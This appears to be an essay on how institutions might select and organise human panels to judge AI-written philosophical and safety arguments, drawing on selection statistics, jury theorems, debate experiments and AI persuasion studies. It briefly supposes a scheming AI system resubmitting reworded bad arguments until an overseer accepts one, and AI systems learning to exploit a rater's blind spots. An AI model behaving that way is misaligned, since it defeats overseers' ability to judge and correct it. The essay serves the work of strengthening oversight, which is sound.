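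If many papers make the same assumption, an overseer who checks each one separately might find nothing wrong, since each may state the assumption openly and reason well from it. She has to notice that the papers share it and ask how likely it is to be false. Dividing the papers among ten overseers would save time, but then nobody might notice the shared assumption. Comparing the papers two at a time may not be enough either, because some patterns only appear across three or more. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and notes whether they match, knowing one of the three results doesn't help predict either of the others, but any two determine the third. An AI system could pick out a few key papers for her to read, but then she would have to trust its choice.

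Bowkis and colleagues briefly consider selecting and training judges carefully. They think this could improve human judgement but probably wouldn't be enough, because human judgement is fundamentally limited. They don't support this with an estimate of how much better the best judges are than the rest. They have more hope for scalable oversight, methods meant to let people judge work they couldn't judge unaided, for instance by splitting a hard question into easier ones.

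However, they also point out that existing methods assume a person can answer each of the easier questions correctly, and that some of these questions will still require judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to a new system. So selecting good judges could matter even if these methods work.

### Can people tell good AI philosophy from persuasive AI philosophy?

Wei Dai, who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, compares philosophy with drawing hands in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024). Image generators at the time often drew hands with six fingers or two thumbs. Dai thought this problem wasn't very hard in the long run, because anybody can see that a hand is wrong, and developers can always take more photographs of hands. Dai thought bad philosophy was much harder to recognize, good examples were scarce, and nobody understood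 the principles of good philosophy well enough to write them down.

In the discussion under the post, Dai adds that progress could give people a false sense of security. Hardly anyone trusted AI systems to do philosophy at the time, but many more people might if the systems came to seem much better than they were, and it could be hard to change their minds. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai suggests that defending people against AI persuasion may require a theory of what philosophy is and how to do it well, which could take decades to develop.

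*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* illustrates the danger with a small experiment. It took the critiques that Cooper and colleagues had rated and examined how an AI judge scored those that a human expert considered almost worthless. The judge scored 29% of the 58 AI-written critiques at least 0.9 out of 1, but only 10% of the 42 human-written ones. This gap may be partly because other AI judges had helped choose which AI-written critiques to include. After training on the expert's ratings, the judge scored none of the almost worthless critiques that high.

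This is somewhat encouraging, since a human expert recognised the critiques as bad and an AI system could learn to do the same. But her rating alone determined whether a critique counted as worthless, so a bad critique that fooled her would have counted as a good one. The experiment therefore can't show how often AI-written arguments fool experts.

*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, is more hopeful. It gives odds of about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One reason is that humans already know things they can't verify, such as that stars too far away to see still exist. Another is that humans acquired some philosophical ability without evolution selecting for it, so developers who aim for it directly might achieve more. A third is that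 philosophy requires few experiments, so AI systems could make progress quickly.

These are good reasons to think that AI systems could become excellent philosophers. They are much weaker as a reply to Dai, who worries that people won't be able to tell whether this has happened. Bentham's Bulldog addresses that worry separately, arguing that people can usually recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Most philosophers, for example, could see how good Derek Parfit was but couldn't write like him. So human philosophers could grade AI systems for skill, not for agreement, until some of the systems became slightly better at philosophy than their graders. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on up an "escalating ladder".

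But an AI system, unlike Parfit, might learn philosophy by writing millions of arguments and keeping whatever habits earned the best grades. A sign of quality that is reliable in human work, such as a careful reply to an obvious objection, could then become a mere habit of style. Small grading errors could also add up. Suppose each generation's grades correlate at 0.9 with the previous generation's, and its errors are unrelated to earlier ones. After ten generations, the correlation with the original philosophers' grades would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. This would be welcome if each generation were correcting the last one's mistakes, but the original philosophers couldn't easily tell whether it was. On Forethought's own podcast, one speaker doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to.

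Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ladder might never lead to a single answer, because the ideal Kantian may be just as skilful as the ideal utilitarian, and suggests comparing several different AI systems and trusting them where they agree. This is reasonable if their errors are independent, but systems that learned from the same books could all make the same mistake, as the ten papers did.

The post credits a different plan to the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build AI systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions. They would test the systems on questions with answers that people can check, then put the philosophical questions to those that do best. People wouldn't need to recognise good philosophy. But the plan again relies on an exam with an answer key, this time for AI systems, and it has the same weakness. The way of reasoning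 that works best in physics may not work best in ethics, where, as Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges, someone may need the right intuitions to begin with.

Dai's worry is more pressing for choosing overseers, because they will have to judge AI-written arguments before anyone knows whether these plans work. But Dai shows that good philosophy is hard to recognise, not that nobody can do it. The six raters in Cooper and colleagues' study agreed fairly well about which critiques were good, and AI had written about half of the dataset.

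### How the job differs from academic philosophy

Besides being new to persuasive machine authors, an academic philosopher would have much less time as an overseer. A philosopher can put an argument aside for a year and come back to it, but under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment publicly on a report about the risks of its models within 30 days of receiving it.

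The overseer would also have far more to read, and an AI author can easily rewrite a rejected argument. Suppose she accepts a bad argument 5% of the time. If an AI system submits 20 versions of it and her verdicts are independent, the chance that she accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Her verdicts probably wouldn't be fully independent, since she would recognise the argument after a while. But if the versions went to 20 different overseers, none of them would know that the others had rejected it.

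The consequences of error also differ. A philosopher who publishes a bad argument usually does little harm, and the replies may even be useful. An overseer may be unable to undo her mistake, and approving a scheming system is much worse than holding back a safe one. If it is 1,000 times as bad, she should approve a system only if the probability that it is scheming is below about 0.1%. In the example of the ten papers, an overseer who treats the papers as independent estimates that probability at 0.02% and approves the system, while one who notices their shared assumption estimates it at 2.5% and refuses.

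Philosophers get little practice at telling such small probabilities apart. A philosopher who is 55% confident in two-boxing can defend it in print for the rest of her career without having to decide whether she should be 60% confident. The difference between 0.02% and 2.5% may even seem unimportant to her, since on most philosophical questions either number would mean "almost certainly false".

### Who judges this work now?

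AI companies and research institutes have published little about who judges conceptual work on AI safety, and less about how they choose these people. Anthropic seems to have published the most detailed rules. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which the company released as a trial in October, concluded that the risk that its models might act against people's intentions in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Two named internal reviewers assessed the report, as did METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

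The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 sets out Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers. They must have significant experience with tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies in AI systems, and should know how such tests can mislead. They need incentives to be candid, and they may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, must also approve the company's choice of reviewers. The chief executive and one other official normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

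These rules on experience and conflicts of interest can exclude people who know too little or have a reason to please the company, but they don't test how well someone judges an argument. Anthropic can also split a report between reviewers by subject. This lets specialists read the parts they know best, but makes it harder for any of them to notice an assumption that several parts share.

Anthropic admits that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews, and calls its approach an experiment. It requires an outside review only if the Trust requests one, or if a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger Zvi, the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report.

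One published review gives an example of an overseer's skill. In a report from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found that the evidence in the report didn't establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

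A reviewer who had asked only whether the conclusion was true might have approved the whole report. After METR found the argument inadequate, it could still use tests to decide what to believe about the model. But an overseer who finds a flaw in an argument about what honesty is will often have no similar tests to use.

METR has also run a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies might go rogue (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). Having one organisation assess all four makes the results easier to compare, but anything METR tends to overlook could affect every assessment.

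The most detailed public record of people judging conceptual arguments is a dataset of rated critiques that still depends heavily on one rater, Emery Cooper. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments by August 2026, and that Cooper had rated all but 16 of them. The ratings now make up 60% of the index, which measures how well AI models reason about conceptual questions. If developers train their systems to score well on it, the systems could learn to make the mistakes that Cooper misses, even if she is a good judge. A larger group of raters would reduce this problem, but somebody would have to choose them. No company or institute seems to have published evidence that the reviewers it selects judge conceptual arguments better than the people it turns away.

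## How much could selecting overseers gain, and what else would help?

Personnel psychologists have a formula for how much better a group gets when an institution selects its members with an imperfect marker. Zeidner and Johnson (1989), in *The Utility of Selection for Military and Civilian Jobs*, trace it to work by Hubert Brogden in the 1940s:

gain in skill = validity of the marker × selection intensity × spread of skill

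The gain is the average skill of the people chosen minus the average skill of all applicants. The spread is the standard deviation of skill among the applicants. The selection intensity is how far the chosen people's average score on the marker is above the average for all applicants, in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve and the institution takes the top 10%, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above average and the selection intensity is 1.755. Breeders use the same formula for crops. *Simulation of sugar kelp (Saccharina latissima) breeding*, for example, gives an intensity of 1.75 for choosing the top 10%.

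People who score far above average on a marker are usually closer to average in skill, because luck and irrelevant abilities also affect the score. With a validity of 0.3, each standard deviation on the marker corresponds on average to 0.3 standard deviations of skill. The gain is therefore 0.3 × 1.755, or about 0.53 standard deviations. The last column of the table assumes that the average applicant catches 60% of bad arguments and that the spread is 10 percentage points.

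| Validity of the marker | Gain from choosing the top 10% | Applicants less skilled than the average person chosen | Bad arguments caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 standard deviations | 70% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 1.05 standard deviations | 85% | 71% |
| 1 (a perfect marker) | 1.76 standard deviations | 96% | 78% |

A validity of 0.3 would be respectable. Zeidner and Johnson cite two surveys of employment tests that found average validities of 0.22 and 0.28, and those tests predicted performance that employers could observe. Selecting overseers with a marker of validity 0.3 would reduce the share of bad arguments they miss from 40% to 35%. That improvement is worth having, but it is small if an AI system can keep submitting new versions of a bad argument.

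A marker this weak is little help in judging any one candidate. It reduces the typical error in predicting a person's skill by less than 5%, and someone chosen with it still has almost a 30% chance of being less skilled than the average applicant. Selection is more dependable for a panel. If the institution chooses ten people, much of the error in individual choices cancels out, and the chance that their average skill is below the applicants' average is only about 4%.

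Recruiting more applicants helps surprisingly little. If the institution chose ten people out of 1,000 instead of 100, the intensity would rise from 1.755 to 2.67, and the gain from 0.53 to 0.80 standard deviations. Doubling the validity would increase the gain more, even with only 100 applicants. The formula also assumes that the top-ranked applicants accept the job. If half decline, the institution has to draw from the top 20% of the 100 applicants, and the gain falls to 0.42.

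The spread is the most uncertain quantity, because nobody seems to have measured how much applicants differ in philosophical judgement. Weather forecasters differed much less from one another than their tasks did. If the same is true of overseers and the spread is only 2 percentage points, even a perfect marker would add less than 4 points. An institution that considers only people with prestigious doctorates may also have narrowed the spread before applying any marker.

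### Where would the validity figure come from?

The limit on judges who score the same arguments twice applies to every marker. A marker's validity can't exceed the square root of its reliability, as *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* states. For example, if two interviewers' scores for the same candidates correlate at 0.25, the validity of one interview can be at most 0.5. Averaging four such interviews would raise the reliability to 0.57 and the limit to about 0.76.

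This is only an upper limit, and trying to raise an exam's reliability can make it less useful. An exam with forty nearly identical questions about invalid syllogisms would give very consistent scores but measure only one narrow skill. An exam that also tests ambiguous words, weak analogies and misplaced confidence might be less consistent across questions but predict an overseer's performance better.

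To find the actual validity, the institution needs some measure of the skill itself, even an imperfect one. Suppose marker scores correlate at 0.21 with experts' ratings of the candidates' work, and those ratings have a reliability of 0.49. Random error in the ratings has multiplied the correlation by √0.49 = 0.7, so the marker's correlation with ratings free of random error would be 0.21 / 0.7 = 0.3. This doesn't correct for errors the experts share. If they all think that misleading people with true sentences is honest, candidates who agree will still get higher ratings after the random error is removed.

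The institution would also need to test about 85 people to have an 80% chance of telling a validity of 0.3 from zero. If it could observe only the people it hired, it would underestimate the validity, because those people all have similar scores on the marker. A validity of 0.3 is a reasonable figure to plan with, but nobody has measured validity for judging philosophical arguments, and for some markers it could be zero.

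### Can a panel make up for mediocre judges?

An institution can also gain by combining several people's verdicts. Condorcet's jury theorem, which Smith applied to agreement among philosophers, assumes that voters choose between two answers, make independent errors, and all have the same better-than-even chance of being right. Under these assumptions, a larger panel with an odd number of members is always more accurate than a smaller one, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

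For example, if each judge is right 60% of the time, a panel of 15 is right about 79% of the time. If better selection raises each judge's accuracy to 65%, the panel's rises to 89%, so a 5-point gain for each judge becomes a 10-point gain for the panel.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption of independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" and replace the theorem with one in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. In *Jury Theorems* (2016), they argue that independence and competence are in tension. One possible reason is that judges tend to be right together about easy arguments and wrong together about misleading ones, so their errors are plausibly independent only among arguments of the same sort. But most judges may well be wrong about the misleading ones, and then voting makes things worse.

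Suppose 80% of arguments are straightforward, and each judge is right about 80% of those. The other 20% are misleading, and each judge is right about only 30% of those. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. If the judges' errors were fully independent, a panel of 15 would be right 95% of the time. But because the judges tend to err on the same arguments, the panel would be right about nearly all the straightforward ones and only 5% of the misleading ones, or about 81% in total. Adding more judges would move the total toward 80%, because the panel would be wrong about nearly all the misleading arguments, which are the ones the institution most needs overseers to judge.

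### Fifteen judges who count as three

A simple formula estimates how much shared errors weaken a panel. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, 15 judges count as 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.3) = 15 / 5.2, or about 2.9 independent judges. At that correlation, two judges who each misjudge 30% of arguments would both misjudge about 15% of them, compared with 9% if they were independent. Even a thousand such judges would count as only 3.3.

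The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's score for an argument is typically off by 0.1, averaging 15 independent scores reduces the typical error to about 0.026, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, it falls only to 0.059. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) points out that the effective number describes the precision of such an average and doesn't directly predict how often a majority vote will be right.

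The best recent measurements are of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. A majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be equivalent to four to six independent judges on similar material, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Philosophers who trained together might well share more errors than annotators recruited from the general public.

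Selecting people who agree with the current experts can raise the correlation between the panel members' errors. Suppose the applicants come equally from two philosophical schools and are all equally accurate. Their errors correlate at 0.5 within a school and at 0.1 between schools. A panel with five people from each school has an average correlation of about 0.28, so its ten members count as about 2.9 independent members. If the current experts all belong to one school and the institution hires the ten applicants who agree with them most, all ten will probably come from that school. The average correlation would then be 0.5, and the ten would count as only about 1.8 independent members.

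Selecting for accuracy can have a similar effect, at least among AI models. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each family, the effective number fell to 1.9. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies, compared with about 0.2 among smaller open models. But the leading models were right so much more often that a majority vote of the three was still slightly more accurate (93%) than a vote of a more varied panel of eleven (92%). So an institution should prefer variety when the candidates are about equally good, but shouldn't hire bad judges to get it.

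Labels such as a model's company or a philosopher's school are a poor guide to who makes the same mistakes. In Kohli's study, each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors contained models from two different companies. A Kantian and a utilitarian who took the same graduate seminar could share more mistakes than two Kantians who have never met. The institution could compare candidates' answers on a test with known answers and avoid choosing several people who missed the same questions.

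### Changing how the panel works

Some changes to the process are cheap enough to make regardless of who is on the panel.

Randomising order and wording has the clearest rationale. If ten overseers responded to the disease problem as Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers did, and all of them read about deaths, about eight would choose the risky programme, and their agreement would look impressive. If five read about deaths and five about lives saved, they would split roughly evenly, and the institution could see that something was wrong. Randomising lowers the correlation between overseers' errors by stopping everyone from being biased in the same direction, though each individual remains as biased as before. It works only for influences that somebody has thought to vary, and whoever rewords an argument must check that the new version means the same thing.

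The case for collecting ratings before discussion is also fairly good. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), small groups of people read a debate, answered a factual question and then discussed it. Before the discussion, 63% answered correctly, and afterwards 62% did. Combining people's separate answers by vote, without discussion, worked better. The groups' votes were right 62.5% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 43% before reading it. Giving confident people more weight raised the final figure to 65%.

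These discussions lasted only three to ten minutes. The raters of philosophical critiques talked for seven or eight hours and found misreadings that they could correct, so long discussions may help more. But people may give in to the majority, as Carro and colleagues observed in AI judges. In panels of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong did so 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, those who were right gave up their answer 11% of the time and those who were wrong 28%, so discussion favored right answers there. People may behave differently, but an institution loses nothing by recording everyone's rating before they talk and keeping it afterwards.

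Overseers should probably also be able to abstain. Carro and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their answers after reading a debate. Overall, 61% of answers were correct, compared with 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 left only 28% of the answers and increased accuracy only to 75%. Confidence therefore predicted accuracy somewhat, but most of the benefit came from dropping the least confident answers.

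This may not carry over to philosophy, where nobody finds out whether their confident verdicts were correct. Abstaining can also make someone look good, since a person who judges only the easy arguments will make few mistakes. The institution should therefore record how often each person abstains and decide in advance what happens to an argument when many do. When many people abstain on an argument that a system is safe, the sensible rule is not to rely on it.

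It is harder to find evidence for appointing a critic, a panel member whose job is to attack whatever the others want to accept. The idea is plausible, because an overseer who likes a conclusion may not look for problems with the argument. But a critic who has to object will always find something to say, and the others may learn to ignore the objections. The institution could test whether a critic helps by giving only some panels one and counting the planted errors and false alarms each panel reports.

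Training could give overseers prompt, clear feedback on planted errors, but not on disputed premises. Feedback can also change what people do without making them much better at it. In one experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 43 elite debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed how far each of their past conversations had changed someone's mind. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were only about one percentage point more persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is a reason for caution about training in general, but it doesn't test training for overseers, because persuading people is a different skill from judging arguments.

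### Would AI debaters help the judges?

Overseers could also use AI systems to find problems in an argument. The best-studied proposal is debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Its supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, so that a judge can reach the right answer on questions she couldn't answer alone.

Carro and colleagues tested this on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three short statements each, with one copy arguing for the true answer and the other for the false one. Roughly half of the human judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Reading the debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. Talking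 to a single AI adviser, which argued for the true answer in some sessions and the false one in others, left accuracy roughly unchanged (51% before and 49% after).

An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%. Among people who started with mainstream views, a single adviser lowered it from 63% to 56%.

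These results are a good reason not to let an overseer rely on one AI adviser, but they are weaker evidence that debate is good enough. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised people's accuracy from below 50%, the level expected from a coin flip, to slightly above it. Carro and colleagues also report that in earlier studies, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but without such an advantage it didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly.

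All these questions had factual answers. In the honesty case, one debater could point out that a model might mislead people with true sentences, which the overseer can confirm by thinking about it. The other debater would reply that such a model is still honest. The overseer would then understand the disagreement better but still have to settle it with her own judgement.

### AI systems that persuade better than experts do

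Hackenburg and colleagues give a reason for caution about any AI assistance. In four experiments with 6,923 people, they compared AI systems with human persuaders, including four world debating champions. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

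The AI systems argued for whatever position the experimenters had assigned, though they may have given people good reasons for it. Of the people who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. If an AI system persuaded an overseer that it was safe, she would have trouble telling whether its argument or the presentation had convinced her.

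Choosing knowledgeable overseers might help a little. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. None of the participants judged arguments professionally, so specialists could be harder to persuade, but the results suggest that ordinary differences in knowledge give limited protection.

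Limiting the AI systems' output did more. They normally wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half per reply. When the researchers held the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. An institution could therefore limit how much an AI system writes to an overseer and give her time before she answers. The length limit might also remove useful detail, and nobody seems to have tested whether these measures make verdicts more accurate. A simpler precaution is to have overseers write down a first verdict before they see any AI commentary, so that someone can examine large changes.

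### Do AI judges have the same biases?

Replacing some people with AI judges would not avoid framing and order effects, because AI judges show them too. All nine models in Kohli's study tended to prefer whichever of two answers came first and was labelled "A", even though their instructions warned against this. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) found that wording pushes models towards wrong answers even when they only have to say whether one quantity is more than, less than or equal to another. Earlier experiments cited in *CogBias* (2026) found framing effects about as large as people's, and sometimes larger in models trained to follow instructions. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it is unsettled whether such effects are larger in AI models than in people.

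Order effects are at least easier to deal with in an AI judge than in a person, who would remember the first attempt. We can show the AI the same two arguments in both orders, with no memory of the first attempt, and discard verdicts that change. This doesn't catch errors that stay the same in both orders, and in Kohli's study, reversing the order of the possible answers left the effective number of judges almost unchanged.

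Debate also helped AI judges less than it helped people. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Both models are now old, and newer ones may judge debates better.

An AI judge could still be valuable on a mixed panel if it makes different mistakes from people. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small open models, so adding the small models doubled the effective number of judges. It is an open question whether people and AI models also share few errors about philosophical arguments. An institution could investigate this by planting errors in arguments.

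### A procedure for choosing ten overseers

The table combines these ideas for an institution that wants a panel of ten. "Evidence" means that experiments or mathematics support the step, though this support usually doesn't come from work on philosophical arguments.

| Step | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attract about 100 applicants from several philosophical traditions and neighbouring fields. | Partly a guess | The selection formula favours a large pool. Different backgrounds may not bring different mistakes. |
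| 2. Exclude anyone who would profit from a particular verdict. | Evidence | Drug companies' funding goes with favourable conclusions. |
| 3. Set an exam with planted errors and sound arguments, and exclude the weakest third. | Partly a guess | The exam tests whether people notice flaws. It may not predict how they judge disputed premises. |
| 4. Have the rest score 30 new, anonymous arguments twice, several weeks apart, with the order and wording changed. Exclude the most erratic. | Evidence | Unreliable scores can't be very accurate. The number 30 is a guess. |
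| 5. Choose the ten best, but when candidates are close, prefer those who missed different errors in the exam. | Partly a guess | Shared errors weaken a panel. Mistakes in the exam may not reveal shared philosophical mistakes. |
| 6. Vary the order and wording of arguments between overseers. | Evidence | Both change philosophers' verdicts. |
| 7. Collect scores and confidence before any discussion, and allow abstentions. | Evidence | Votes did well and confidence was informative, on factual questions. |
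| 8. Make a different member the critic each week. | Guess | There is little direct evidence. |
| 9. After the first scores, show a short debate between two AI systems, never a single AI adviser. | Partly a guess | Debate helped people with factual questions. The limit on length is untested. |
| 10. Mix planted errors into the real work and tell overseers which ones they missed. | Partly a guess | Clear feedback builds skill. The skill may be narrow. |

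The institution should also check whether its selection worked, by having ten randomly chosen applicants judge some of the same planted errors as the panel. This alone is unlikely to give a clear answer, because if selection improved skill by 0.53 standard deviations, each group would need about 56 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several institutions would have to use the same tests and pool their results.
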